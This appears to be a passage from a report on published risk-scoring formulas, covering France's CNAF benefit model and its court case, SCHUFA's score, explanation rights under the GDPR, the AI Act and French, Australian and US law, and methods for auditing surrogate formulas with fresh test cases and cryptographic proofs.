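The formula's weights depend on how the target is defined. Over six months, a household that receives €100 a month reaches the €600 threshold only if it was entitled to nothing, while one that receives €1,400 a month reaches it with an error of about 7%. CNAF acknowledges that larger benefits therefore automatically raise the risk, which helps explain the ratio of 2.9 for the highest amounts. If the target were an error of, say, 20% of a household's benefits, the same data could produce quite different weights.

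CNAF kept the €600 threshold from 2018, although inflation has since reduced its real value. When the working group asked how a €1,000 threshold would change the results, the agency replied that it could not say without building a new model, which would take a disproportionate amount of work. Anyone with the training data could quickly refit the existing variables to the higher threshold and see roughly which groups moved up or down, though a full answer might require a new model.

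The model is also designed to detect only overpayments, although errors can leave households underpaid too. CNAF's explanation is that 90% of underpayments are corrected within two years, compared with 40% of overpayments. That is a sensible reason if the purpose is to find errors that would otherwise persist. Some households still remain underpaid, and no model is used to find them. However, a check can uncover either kind of error, and a quarter of the money corrected through checks goes to recipients.

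### The case before the Conseil d'État

The lawsuit began well before CNAF released the new code, and it mainly concerns the older model. CNAF had refused to disclose that model, arguing that publication would undermine the fight against fraud. Viva Magazine's *La Quadrature du Net dénonce l'algorithme de la CNAF* reports that in 2023 CNAF handed over two still earlier versions with some criteria blacked out. Five days after publishing the new code, CNAF was still defending the old model's secrecy in court. La Quadrature du Net formally requested the older model on 28 January 2026, after CNAF had replaced it.

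The organisations argue first that the score itself is an automated decision. They rely on a 2023 ruling about SCHUFA, in which the EU's Court of Justice treated the calculation of a person's creditworthiness as a decision. CNAF answers that its staff decide whether to open a check, and that a check only obliges the household to answer questions.

The organisations also allege indirect discrimination, because the scores expose poor households, single mothers and foreigners to more checks. In the alternative, they allege direct discrimination, for which they can now cite the published ratios. They argue that any ratio above 1 for a characteristic such as a low income or a partner without work amounts to worse treatment on grounds that French law protects. CNAF replies that it needs the same facts to calculate benefits. The organisations consider this reply confused, because a fact may be necessary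 to calculate a payment without being a fair reason to investigate someone.

CNAF acknowledges that the model selects more low-income households than well-off ones. It says this is unavoidable when benefits depend on income, and that any other method would shift the burden to someone else. Random selection, for example, would mean more checks on households with no income, which make fewer errors than those with low and irregular earnings. The random-sample figures support this last claim: 15% of households with no income had a target overpayment, compared with 26% of those earning between 60% and 100% of the minimum wage.

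The Défenseur des droits, France's independent rights ombudsman, largely sided with the organisations. In its October 2025 observations, it concluded that CNAF had neither shown that the extra checks on protected groups were necessary and appropriate nor ruled out indirect discrimination. It also rejected the idea that checks have no significant effect, since they cause anxiety and intrude on private life. Génération-NT's *L'algorithme de la CAF est désormais dans le viseur de 25 organisations* reports that the ombudsman considered a presumption of indirect discrimination established. These observations predate the release of the new code, so they do not assess the published model.

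La Quadrature du Net expected a public hearing in spring 2026 and wants the court to refer the case to the Court of Justice. The Défenseur des droits left CNAF's model out of the analysis in *La lutte contre la fraude aux prestations sociales* (2026) because the case was still pending when it completed the report in April. It advises benefit agencies in general to do more than publish code, by justifying the target, variables, cut-off points and weights, keeping some checks random, and comparing error rates between groups.

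The release has therefore helped the two sides unequally. It gave the organisations exact figures for their claim of direct discrimination, but their stronger evidence of indirect discrimination comes from an internal study that CNAF now calls unreliable. The court cannot learn from the release how the older model worked. The organisations have added a fallback request that the court end the scoring from January 2026, when the new model came into use.

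### SCHUFA's points score

SCHUFA's new score is a points score with twelve criteria. Each criterion has a few possible answers, each answer is worth a fixed number of points, and the total is the score. The arithmetic resembles CNAF's, except that it adds points instead of multiplying ratios.

Before this, SCHUFA kept its real model secret and offered a public simulator that estimated a consumer's score class. The simulator was a surrogate, so its usefulness depended on how closely its estimates matched the real model's results, especially for people with unusual credit histories. With the new score, consumers can apply the actual rule to their own records.

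The published table also lets consumers check SCHUFA. If they recompute their scores and get different totals from the ones SCHUFA reports, either their records contain an error or SCHUFA is not following its own table. A consumer who finds a mistake in their record can work out exactly how many points it lowered their score, whereas the prisoner who found a mistake on his COMPAS form could not show that it had affected his.

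The table does not show whether the points reflect real differences in repayment. Checking that would require data on defaults. The table also leaves out the lender's minimum score for a loan and any other information the lender uses, so a consumer who knows their exact score may still not know why a bank refused them.

### The case for simple models

Cynthia Rudin, who led the reanalysis of COMPAS, made the best-known case for models of this kind in 2019. She argued that in high-stakes decisions, operators should deploy simple models instead of explaining complex ones, because an explanation that sometimes disagrees with the complex model will be wrong about some people, who have no way of knowing. If the explanation always agreed, the operator could use it instead of the model.

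She also disputed the common belief that simpler models are less accurate. When the inputs are meaningful quantities, such as age or number of arrests, many different models often predict about equally well, so there is a good chance that at least one of them is simple. Her main example was a list of three rules, fitted to the Florida data, that was about as accurate as COMPAS. It predicts a new arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences.

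The first argument is strong where a good simple model exists. When the model is public, as in the French case, nobody has to argue about output fidelity, and the operator cannot use a flattering surrogate to make the model look fairer than it is. The French dispute is now about the target, the effects on groups and the role of staff, which are more useful to debate than the shape of a hidden age curve.

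Accuracy is a more open question and varies with the task. Bagrow and Bongard's more readable networks lost little or no accuracy, but even those were far more complicated than a points table. Language models lose much more accuracy, as Tan and colleagues found when they replaced parts of one with formulas.

A small loss of accuracy can matter at CNAF's scale. If a more complex model raised the success rate of the agency's 166,000 annual score-based checks by one percentage point, about 1,660 fewer households a year would face a check that found nothing. CNAF plans to compare its model with random selection and with choosing the households that receive the most money, but neither comparison will measure what it lost by choosing logistic regression. To measure that, it would need to fit a more complex model to the same random sample and test both models on files not used to fit either one.

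Critics also worry that simple published models adapt too slowly or invite manipulation. CNAF kept its older model in use from late 2019 until January 2026, despite two major benefit reforms, because it freezes its models for several years so that they are not trained on the results of checks they triggered. The model's simplicity was not the cause, since a regression with 11 variables is easy to refit.

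Manipulation is a limited risk when the agency already holds most of the data. Few people would turn down a benefit or ask an adult child to move out just to lower their score. But a household can avoid the correction variable's 2.9 ratio by leaving a pre-filled figure unchanged. CNAF says that most corrections are wrong, but 52% of the files in this category had no target overpayment. Some people who find an error on their form may now leave it uncorrected rather than risk a check.

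Rudin's more modest proposal, which addresses the uncertainty about accuracy, would require any operator that deploys a complex model to report how well a simple one performs on the same task. This comparison takes little work for credit or benefits, where a model typically has a few dozen named inputs. An operator that has not run it has no basis for saying it needs the complex model.

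## What disclosure laws require

Rudin's proposal would require operators to justify using a complex model. Existing laws mostly let them use one but require them to disclose something about it. Depending on the law, this may be the formula, the reasons for one decision, or only a general description. The laws also differ in whether the disclosure has to match what the system does.

### A refused phone contract

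In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer known in court papers as CK, based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The EU's data-protection regulation, the GDPR, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions that significantly affect them. Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weighting, and said that trade secrecy excused it from telling her more.

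An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the firm had not explained enough. The firm disclosed nothing more, but the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the firm had met its obligation. CK went back to court. By then there were clear signs that the firm's account was also wrong, because the information it had given her, including a score, suggested very good credit standing, while the actual assessment had led to the refusal.

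The Vienna court asked an expert what the firm should disclose. The expert listed CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value CK had received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data receive the same value. The expert also wanted CK to have a list of scores calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so she could check the disclosure. CK could have measured the output fidelity of the firm's formula if she also had the data behind those scores.

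The Vienna court referred the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union, which held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that people are entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, and operators must give one even if the system is complicated. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough on its own, because neither is concise and intelligible. In its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the court applies this to "the mere communication of an algorithm". Operators may still hand over a formula if they also explain it.

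The court reasoned from the purpose of the right, which is to let people contest a decision. It suggested that the Vienna court might accept an explanation of how much the result would have changed if the personal data had been different.

The Vienna court had also asked whether CK must receive enough information to check that the decision was based on it. The judgment gives her no general right to make that check, and it does not adopt the expert's list. If the Vienna court finds that Dun & Bradstreet's actual assessment differed from the "equal weighting" result, the judgment requires the company to explain why.

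The Court of Justice ruled that an operator that considers information a trade secret must give it to the data-protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. The same procedure applies to other people's personal data, such as the comparison scores that the expert wanted. Austrian law generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret. The judgment rules this out because a country cannot decide the outcome of the weighing in advance. Less than two weeks later, Austria's data-protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the credit agencies' trade association to point out the ruling.

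### Article 86 of the EU AI Act

The GDPR right is weaker when a person makes the final decision. If a loan officer reads the score but uses their own judgment to decide, the applicant may not be able to demand the logic behind the score. The EU's AI Act addresses such cases in *Article 86*, as published by the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk. It covers decisions that an organisation takes "on the basis of" the output of certain high-risk systems, including those used for credit scoring, hiring and public benefits. People can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision if it significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

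Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. It does not mention formulas or weights, and it does not contain the words "actually applied" or any other express standard of accuracy. BEUC (2026), the European consumer organisation, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* that the explanations must let people challenge decisions effectively. The Court of Justice read the GDPR the same way, so it would probably not accept a false explanation as "meaningful".

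It is less clear when people can use the right. *Enlightenment 4.0* (2025), a consumer manual from Austria's social ministry, gave the start date as 2 August 2026. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed parts of the Act. For the systems that Article 86 covers, the classification rules and most operators' duties, which are in Chapter III, now apply from 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in Chapter IX. The amended timetable, which the compliance company Holistic AI reproduces in *Article 113*, gives it no date of its own, so the general date of 2 August 2026 still applies. *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, also describes the Act as generally applicable from that day.

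The right already exists formally, but an operator could argue for delay on two grounds. The rules that classify a system as high-risk do not yet apply, and the amended Act exempts high-risk systems that were in use before the postponed rules start, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. On a literal reading, a private lender that introduced its model in 2026 and never redesigned it might never have to explain a decision under Article 86, and a benefits agency might not have to until August 2030. A court could take a broader view, since explaining a decision is much less demanding than meeting the technical requirements that lawmakers wanted to delay.

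### French rules for public bodies

French law comes closest to requiring the formula itself, but only from public bodies. Under the Digital Republic Act of 2016 and its implementing decree, an authority that bases a decision about a person on an algorithm must say so in the decision. If the person asks, the authority must explain in intelligible form

- how, and how much, the algorithm contributed to the decision
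- which data it processed and where they came from
- its parameters and, where relevant, their weights, as applied to that person
- the operations it carried out.

All but the smallest public bodies must also publish the rules of the main algorithms on which they base such decisions. Both duties have exceptions for protected secrets, including information whose release would make offences harder to detect. CNAF gave a similar reason for withholding its older risk model. Whether the duties apply also depends on what counts as a decision, which is disputed in the CNAF case.

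In June 2018 the Conseil constitutionnel, France's constitutional court, reviewed a law that expanded the use of fully automated administrative decisions. It upheld the law on condition that the authority controls the algorithm and any changes to it well enough to explain to the person affected, in detail and in intelligible form, how it was applied to them. An authority therefore cannot base a decision solely on an algorithm that revises its own rules without the authority's control and approval. It also cannot base a decision solely on an algorithm whose workings it cannot disclose for reasons of secrecy.

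This condition limits which systems an authority may use, whereas the other laws mainly regulate what operators must disclose about systems they choose freely. It does not ban neural networks, because a network whose weights stay fixed after training does not revise its own rules, but the authority must still be able to explain the network's results.

### A general description in Australia

Australia's new duty requires much less detail, but it covers businesses as well as government agencies. It starts on 10 December 2026. As the law firm Corrs explains in *Automated decision making*, the duty applies when a computer program that uses someone's personal information makes a decision, or does something substantially and directly related to making one, and the decision is likely to significantly affect that person's rights or interests. It therefore also covers many cases where a human makes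 the final decision.

The organisation only has to add some information to its privacy policy. *Transparency in automated decision-making*, by another law firm, Hamilton Locke, lists what the policy must include: the kinds of personal information the programs use, the kinds of decisions they make alone, and the kinds of decisions they substantially contribute to. A lender could probably comply by stating that it uses applicants' income and address to assess credit applications automatically. It would not have to reveal any weight or threshold, or give a refused applicant a reason.

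The privacy regulator, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), asked for views on the extent of disclosure and best practice in its *ADM Issues Paper* (2026). Its guidance was due in September 2026, according to *Automated decision making transparency under the Privacy Act* by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin. The regulator can recommend a fuller explanation in its guidance, but it cannot add one to the list in the Act.

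Even this modest duty could change what the public learns. When the regulator reviewed 23 government agencies, only four disclosed their use of automated decision-making. That count does not show how many of the other 19 used it, which an outsider would want to know before asking for a formula.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

Since the 1970s, US law has required lenders to tell applicants why they were refused credit. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rules, Regulation B, a lender must give the specific principal reasons, either automatically or on request, but does not have to disclose its formula. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB, 2023) pointed out in a circular that the reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors" the lender actually considered or scored.

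This accuracy requirement applies to the factors, not to the whole rule. Under the official commentary on Regulation B, a lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. A notice may list "length of residence" without mentioning that the residence was too short. A lender that uses a scoring system may pick the reasons by any of several methods. For example, it can choose the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for all applicants, or the average for those who only just passed. Two lenders with the same model and the same applicant could therefore give different reasons and both comply. But a lender may not leave out a factor that was a principal reason.

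The CFPB's guidance on complex models has changed more than the rules have. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022–03* (2022), the CFPB said that lenders had to give specific reasons even if their algorithms were too complex for them to identify those reasons. It also warned that explanations fitted after the fact only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to validate them. The CFPB withdrew this circular in May 2025, and its website now marks the 2023 circular as archived. The trade publication National Mortgage Professional reports, in *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices*, that a new circular of 5 May 2026 again holds lenders that use machine learning responsible for giving specific and accurate reasons. Lenders had this duty throughout because it comes from the Act and Regulation B, not the circulars.

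A revision of Regulation B that took effect on 21 July 2026 limits what applicants can do with an explanation. The law firm Cooley lists three main changes in *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. None concerns refusal notices, but one removes the "effects test", under which a lender could be liable for a neutral-looking rule that disproportionately harmed a protected group. If a notice revealed that a lender had a higher income threshold in one district, an applicant could no longer use that test to challenge the threshold under Regulation B.

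### Whether a symbolic surrogate would comply

| Law | What the operator must provide | Standard of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | An explanation of one person's result | Must describe the procedure actually applied |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The system's role and the main elements of one decision | "Clear and meaningful" |
| French law (public bodies) | Published rules, and the parameters and weights applied to one person | Must be the algorithm's own rules |
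| Australian privacy law | Kinds of data and kinds of decisions | Policy must be clear and up to date |
| US credit law | Specific principal reasons for one refusal | Must accurately describe the factors used |

None of these laws mentions symbolic surrogates, so whether one would satisfy them has to be inferred from their wording. The invented lender, whose income threshold is 45,000 in one district and 30,000 elsewhere, can serve as a test case for the surrogate "income above 30,000".

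Under the GDPR, this surrogate should fail for people in the district. A resident who earns 40,000 would notice the problem immediately, because the formula accepts her but the lender has refused her. Her case is much like CK's, where the firm's account indicated a good score. A resident who earns 25,000 would not notice, because the formula and the model both reject him. According to the formula, he needs just over 5,000 more, but he actually needs just over 20,000 more. He would discover the error only if he got a raise and applied again.

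The lender can give the kind of explanation the Court of Justice suggested by changing the applicant's income, running the model again and reporting the result. A surrogate that is accurate for similar applications could also support such an explanation, but the lender does not need one because it has the model.

The phrase "actually applied" is harder to interpret. If it refers to the model's internal steps, even a surrogate that matches every decision might not comply. The court's suggestion about changed data supports a more practical reading. Under that reading, such a surrogate would comply if it identifies the right data and predicts how changes to them affect the result.

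A surrogate is less likely to satisfy French law, which requires disclosure of the algorithm's own rules and operations. A fitted formula is a different set of rules, no matter how closely its outputs match the model's. A surrogate might help an authority explain a complex model, but it could not replace disclosure of the parameters and weights.

In the United States, a surrogate can comply only if it identifies the right factors, which high output fidelity does not guarantee. The housing-association formula agrees with the lender's model for 99.95% of applicants, but a notice based on it would break the rule because the model never uses tenancy. A notice that gives only "income" as the reason would probably comply for the resident who earns 25,000, because his income is below both thresholds and the lender does not have to say which one it applied. The same notice would be doubtful for the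 resident who earns 40,000, because the district was a principal reason for her refusal.

The Australian duty does not require a surrogate, and using one to write the privacy policy could cause a breach. If a lender's surrogate were "income above 30,000", a policy based on it would list income but omit applicants' addresses, which the model also uses. A policy that listed both would be accurate but would not help applicants work out their chances of getting a loan.

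Article 86 leaves the most room for an explanation that is readable but inaccurate. A lender could tell the resident who earns 40,000 that its system assessed her income and returned a negative result, which a loan officer confirmed. This explanation sounds clear, describes the system's role and names one main element of the decision, but it omits the district. A court might reject it as not meaningful, but only if someone discovered the omission.

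The same difficulty arises under the stricter laws, because the person who receives an explanation usually cannot compare it with the model. EU data-protection authorities could make the comparison, because they can demand all the information they need from an operator. But they might not do so unless someone complains, and a plausible explanation gives people little reason to complain. CK had reason to complain, because she had been refused despite an apparently good score, but the City of Vienna still accepted the firm's account.

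## Tests a formula should pass before a government publishes it

Comparing Dun & Bradstreet's account with CK's own result would have shown the City of Vienna that something was wrong. A government needs to test a formula much more thoroughly than that before publishing it, because most people who rely on it cannot check it.

The table lists nine steps in the order an auditor should take them. Some come from published work, including two papers on certifying models that operators keep secret: *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) and *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026). The others, marked as inferred in the last column, are based on failures that researchers and journalists have found.

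| Step | Failure it catches | Access needed | What it cannot show | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. State whether the formula matches tested cases, new kinds of case or the computation | A claim that goes beyond the evidence | None | Whether the claim is true | Barez and colleagues for fixing the scope first; inferred for the three claims |
| 2. Confirm that the audited model is the deployed version, including data preparation, thresholds and overrides | An audit of the wrong system | Code, settings and records of final decisions | Whether the operator will change the system tomorrow | Scaramuzza and colleagues for the model; inferred for the rest |
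| 3. Test on fresh cases | A formula or model tailored to known test cases | Queries or recent decisions | That there are no rare exceptions | Luck and colleagues |
| 4. Test each group | Errors concentrated in a small group | As for step 3, plus each person's group | Errors in groups that nobody recorded | Shamsabadi and colleagues |
| 5. Test near thresholds and with pairs of cases that differ in one input | A wrong cut-off or a wrong input | Queries | Effects of inputs that nobody varied | Long-standing practice in discrimination testing for pairs; inferred for thresholds |
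| 6. Refit on new samples and compare the formulas | A formula that depends on one lucky search | Queries or many past decisions, plus the search code | That a stable formula is right | Barez and colleagues; Hinns and colleagues |
| 7. Test on out-of-distribution cases | A formula that fails when applicants change | Queries | Results for kinds of case that nobody tried | Inferred from experiments such as those of Friedman and colleagues |
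| 8. If the claim is about the computation, run intervention tests | Right outputs from the wrong steps | Weights, or a way to run interventions | That no other explanation would pass | Barez and colleagues |
| 9. Retest after every update | An outdated formula | As for the earlier steps, plus notice of updates | Anything about updates the operator hides | Laws listed by Cen and Alur for major changes; inferred for small ones |

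### The claim and the deployed version

Before seeing any results, the auditor should write down the claim, the largest disagreement they will accept and the longest formula they will publish. Otherwise they can pick a standard the formula already meets. Suzuki and Wang conclude that AI governance should start from the premise that explanations are never completely faithful. This premise is too pessimistic for a points table, but it is a good reason to require an error figure for every surrogate.

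An auditor who claims only that the formula matches the model on tested cases can skip steps 7 and 8. If the formula is the model itself, the auditor mostly needs to recalculate recorded decisions in steps 3 to 8, but still has to measure how the model treats each group.

Volkswagen programmed its cars to behave differently during emissions tests. Scaramuzza and colleagues warn that an operator could similarly submit one model for audit and run another, a risk they call the "deployment integrity gap." To check for this, an auditor can draw a random sample of decisions from the lender's ordinary business, run the original applications through the audited model, and compare the results with the letters applicants received, which reflect the whole deployed system, including its human steps.

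Human steps in the process can cause more wrong predictions than the formula's own errors. The invented lender's model refuses 4,100 of its 10,000 applicants. If loan officers overturn one in ten refusals, 410 final decisions differ from the model's. A formula that matches the model perfectly would then predict only 95.9% of final decisions correctly. A sample of 300 decisions would contain about 12 such differences, enough to alert the auditor.

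### How many fresh cases

Luck and colleagues show why the cases have to be fresh. In their experiments, a model's provider saw the audit data in advance and forged training data to suit it. A model honestly trained on the forged data was right on more than 99% of the audit cases but less than 30% of new cases of the same kind. Standard statistical comparisons of the training data with the audit data did not reveal the forgery.

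Their remedy is to use test data independent of both the model and its training data. The operator should therefore freeze the model, and the analyst should freeze the formula, before anyone draws the test cases. An analyst who knew the cases could tailor the formula to them, as the provider tailored the model.

The number of cases determines how strong a claim the auditor can make. Suppose the formula and the model disagree in a share p of all cases. The chance that n random cases contain no disagreement is

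(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

This chance falls to 5% when pn is about 3. An auditor who finds no disagreement can therefore say with 95% confidence that p is at most about 3/n, which is 0.1% for 3,000 cases. One disagreement among the 3,000 would raise this limit to 0.16%, and ten would raise it to 0.57%.

The limit for a small group is much higher because the sample contains few of its members. The table assumes that the auditor finds no disagreement and that the group makes up 2% of all cases.

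| Random cases | Limit on overall error | Cases from the group | Limit on the group's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 6 | 39% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 60 | 5% |
| 15,000 | 0.02% | 300 | 1% |
| 150,000 | 0.002% | 3,000 | 0.1% |

An auditor with query access can reach the last limit by submitting 3,000 applications from the group, instead of needing 150,000 cases. Someone with only the lender's file has just 200 district residents to work with, enough to lower the limit to 1.5% at best.

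Testing many groups also increases the risk that at least one limit is wrong by chance. To be 95% confident in the limits for 20 groups at once, the auditor has to replace 3/n with about 6/n. A 1% limit for each group then takes 600 cases per group, or 12,000 in all.

When the sample is small, the outcome of a test can also depend on who has the burden of proof. Cen and Alur propose treating an audit as a hypothesis test, where the starting assumption works like a legal presumption and whoever wants to overturn it must supply the proof. Suppose an auditor tests 60 district residents and finds one disagreement. If the starting assumption is that the formula is wrong about at most 1% of residents, this result doesn't overturn it, because even at a 1% error rate an auditor would find one or more disagreements 45% of the time. If the publisher must instead prove that the error rate is below 1%,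 60 cases are too few even with no disagreements. A government should accept the burden of proving that its formula is accurate, because it chooses whether to publish and can usually obtain more cases than the people affected can.

### Thresholds and pairs

Some wrong formulas pass both the overall test and the group test. One applies the invented lender's higher threshold to housing-association tenants instead of district residents. In 3,000 random cases, it would produce 1.5 disagreements on average and would have a 22% chance of producing none. The auditor's conclusion that the error is below 0.1% would be correct, but the formula would still use the wrong input.

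The auditor can expose the formula's error with two applications, both from district residents who earn 40,000, only one of whom rents from the housing association. The model refuses both, but the formula accepts the resident who doesn't rent from the association.

Pairs have to cover a range of starting points. For example, moving an applicant into the district changes the decision at an income of 40,000 but not at 20,000 or 50,000. Casper and colleagues warn more generally that changing inputs and watching the outputs may not reliably identify causes. Pairs should also start from real applications, so that the system cannot easily detect that they are tests.

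Auditors can find a cut-off by repeatedly halving the range in which it could lie. If incomes run from zero to 100,000, ten queries locate the cut-off to within 100. Doing this in each of 50 districts takes 500 queries and would reveal the lender's exception. Random cases would rarely fall close enough to a cut-off to do the same. The method assumes that a higher income never turns an acceptance into a refusal, which auditors can test with a few random checks above and below the cut-off.

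### Refitting the formula

Barez and colleagues recommend repeating an analysis with different random seeds and settings and reporting which findings hold every time. An auditor who did this would not have published any one of the five laws of gravity that PySR produced for the same transformer. Hinns and colleagues add that someone other than the provider should set the seeds, for example by declaring a list in advance, and that the provider should disclose how much computation it used. Time limits are a poor measure of computation because a faster computer tries more candidates in the same time.

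Formulas that look different can be equivalent, so the auditor should compare their outputs on the same cases as well as their inputs. Barez and colleagues offer a simple measure of how much a result depends on the analyst's settings:

sensitivity = (highest result − lowest result) / average result

Suppose refits with different maximum lengths agree with the lender's model for 99% to 100% of all applicants, but for 50% to 100% of district residents, averaging 80%. The sensitivity is about 0.01 overall but 0.63 in the district. An auditor who looked only at overall agreement would think the choice of length hardly mattered.

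If twenty refits all include the district, we can say with 95% confidence that at least 86% of such refits would include it. The formula could still be wrong, because if the analyst leaves the district out of the data, every refit will omit it even if the model uses it.

### New kinds of case, internal steps and updates

Sometimes only the mix of applicants changes. The auditor can then calculate the new error from the group results:

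overall error = sum of (each group's share × its error)

This predicts, without a new test, that agreement for the hypothetical lender will fall from 99% to 90% after it advertises in the district, as long as the residents are similar to before.

New kinds of applicant require new queries. A lender that plans to accept 17-year-olds, or people paid in a foreign currency, has no past applications from such people to sample at random, so the 3/n limit does not apply. The auditor can only list the kinds of case they tried and restrict the published claim to those.

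For claims about the computation, Barez and colleagues recommend comparing the results of intervention tests with those for random, equally large parts of the network. They also measure a part's specificity, which is its effect on the behaviour in question divided by the sum of its effects on all behaviours tested. If disabling a supposed "district" component lowers accuracy by 45 points both in the district and elsewhere, its specificity is only 0.5, and it probably does something more general. Barez and colleagues concede that the pass marks for such tests may be arbitrary.

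Any of these results may no longer hold after the model is updated. Scaramuzza and colleagues identify a model by a digital fingerprint of its files, which changes whenever the operator alters a weight or recalibrates the model. A register could use a changed fingerprint as the signal to retest. Each retest needs new cases, since Luck and colleagues warn against reusing test data that the operator has seen. The queries need little redesign because they do not depend on how the model works inside, as Cen and Alur note.

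### Proofs that a particular model gave an answer

An operator that keeps its model secret can still prove some things about it. Before the audit, the operator publishes a commitment, a short string calculated from the weights. The string reveals nothing about the weights, but it prevents the operator from later passing off different weights as the original ones. The operator can then supply zero-knowledge proofs, which let others verify that a calculation used the committed weights without having to see those weights.

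*ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to explanations. With each decision, a bank sends the customer a LIME explanation and a proof that the committed model produced the decision and that the bank calculated the explanation correctly. Because LIME relies on random samples, a bank could search for a sample that produces a flattering explanation. To prevent this, the bank commits to one random number in advance, the customer supplies another, and the two determine the sample.

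The networks in these experiments had only two layers of 16 units. With the standard form of LIME, the bank took up to about 1.5 minutes to produce each proof, and the customer took about 0.12 seconds to check it. Each proof was 13 kilobytes.

Symbolic surrogates need a simpler proof, because it doesn't have to cover the search for the formula. The operator only has to prove the model's outputs on the test cases, and the auditor can calculate the formula's outputs without the operator's help. Scaramuzza and colleagues timed such proofs for a small credit-risk network with 24 inputs. On a single workstation, one output took 0.74 seconds to prove and 0.15 seconds to check. At that rate, an operator could prove the outputs for 3,000 test cases in about 37 minutes, and the auditor could check them in less than eight minutes.

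The operator could also prove a random selection of its everyday decisions. Suppose a lender makes 100,000 decisions a year and secretly uses a different model for 1% of them. If it has to prove one decision in 1,000, the selection has a 37% chance of missing all the affected decisions. If it has to prove one in 100, the chance is less than 1 in 20,000, and the proofs take about 12 minutes of computing a year. The auditor has to select the decisions after the lender has recorded them.

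These proofs apply to a version of the model with rounded numbers, which can make a different decision than the deployed model about someone very close to a threshold. In the experiments by Yadav and colleagues, rounding reduced accuracy by about 1%. An operator can avoid the discrepancy by deploying the rounded version.

A proof also cannot show that a model is fair. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that an operator could train a model to give biased decisions with innocent-looking explanations, and suggest proofs of training as a remedy. *ZKBoost* (2026) provides such proofs for XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, by letting the operator prove that the committed model results from the stated training method and a committed dataset. But the attack by Luck and colleagues follows the stated training method on forged data, so a proof of training alone would not stop it. Of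 the nine certification schemes they reviewed, six were at least partly vulnerable.

Proofs for the largest models are still impractical. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the four vendors it examined offered them, and that for frontier models they added far too much time and computation to be commercially viable. Newer designs are meant to reduce or divide the work. *NanoZK* (2026) proves a language model's output layer by layer. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) is designed for commercial language-model services and processes only the weights the model used for a given answer.

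Secure hardware is an alternative that takes less computing time. Scaramuzza and colleagues cite studies of image models in which it multiplied computing time by between 1.05 and 2.13. But users have to trust the hardware manufacturer, and a flaw in the chip could undermine the guarantee. Neither method covers data preparation before the model runs or a loan officer's override afterwards, unless the operator includes those steps.

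### How much access auditors should get

Casper and colleagues argue that audits based on queries alone are not rigorous. Auditors who can only query a system cannot separately test its parts, such as a filter that blocks some inputs before they reach the model. If the developer knows the tests, it can correct the outputs on those test cases without fixing the underlying flaw. Casper and colleagues therefore want auditors to have the weights, code, training data and internal test results.

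Cen and Alur agree that queries are not always enough, since auditors cannot use them to learn what a developer intended or whether it followed good practice. But they think full access is often unnecessary, partly because regulators cannot design a separate audit for every system. Goyal and colleagues suggest that operators and auditors could bargain, with the operator offering more queries or computing power instead of access to the model. That would be enough to measure a gap between groups, but not to detect manipulated answers, a task for which access to the network's early layers helped most.

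Operators object that deeper access threatens trade secrets and security, and these risks are real. Goyal and colleagues note that people have used even ordinary queries to extract training data and copy models, and *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) warns that partial access to a model's internals could reveal details of its design. Lobbying the European Union in 2021, Google went further and claimed that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, which Casper and colleagues call unsubstantiated.

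As safeguards, auditors could run their tests on the operator's servers without being able to copy the weights, or work in a secure room on its premises. The International Atomic Energy Agency already sends more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to nuclear sites, and financial auditors sign confidentiality agreements and follow rules on conflicts of interest. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that, in practice, outside evaluators of the most advanced models rarely if ever see training data, internals or even basic documentation, and that what they do see depends on the developer.

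The security argument is much weaker for a lender's model with 20 inputs than for a frontier model that criminals could misuse. Trade secrecy is a better reason to keep the weights out of a public register than to keep them from an auditor bound to confidentiality.

For most formulas, step 2 is a better argument for deeper access than intervention tests are. Auditors need to trace the computation only if they make a claim about it, but they all need to know that the answers come from the deployed model. Queries alone cannot establish this if the operator is willing to cheat. Access to the code and decision records, or proofs tied to a commitment, would address that problem without making the model public.

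### Gaming as an objection to publication

Operators also argue that people will game a published formula. CNAF made this argument when it refused to release its older risk model. How serious the problem is depends on the inputs. Nobody can change their age, and a lender that checks payslips faces little risk from applicants who exaggerate their income. Publishing the formula can also help applicants, for example if someone reads it, finds a better-paid job and then qualifies for a loan.

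The objection to publishing is strongest when applicants can easily change an input without changing what it is supposed to measure. For example, if a lender gives points for having a savings account, applicants could open an empty one the day before they apply. An operator that wants an exemption should have to name the input, explain how people could manipulate it and say why the operator cannot check it. The operator could then withhold that input's weight and publish the rest of the formula.

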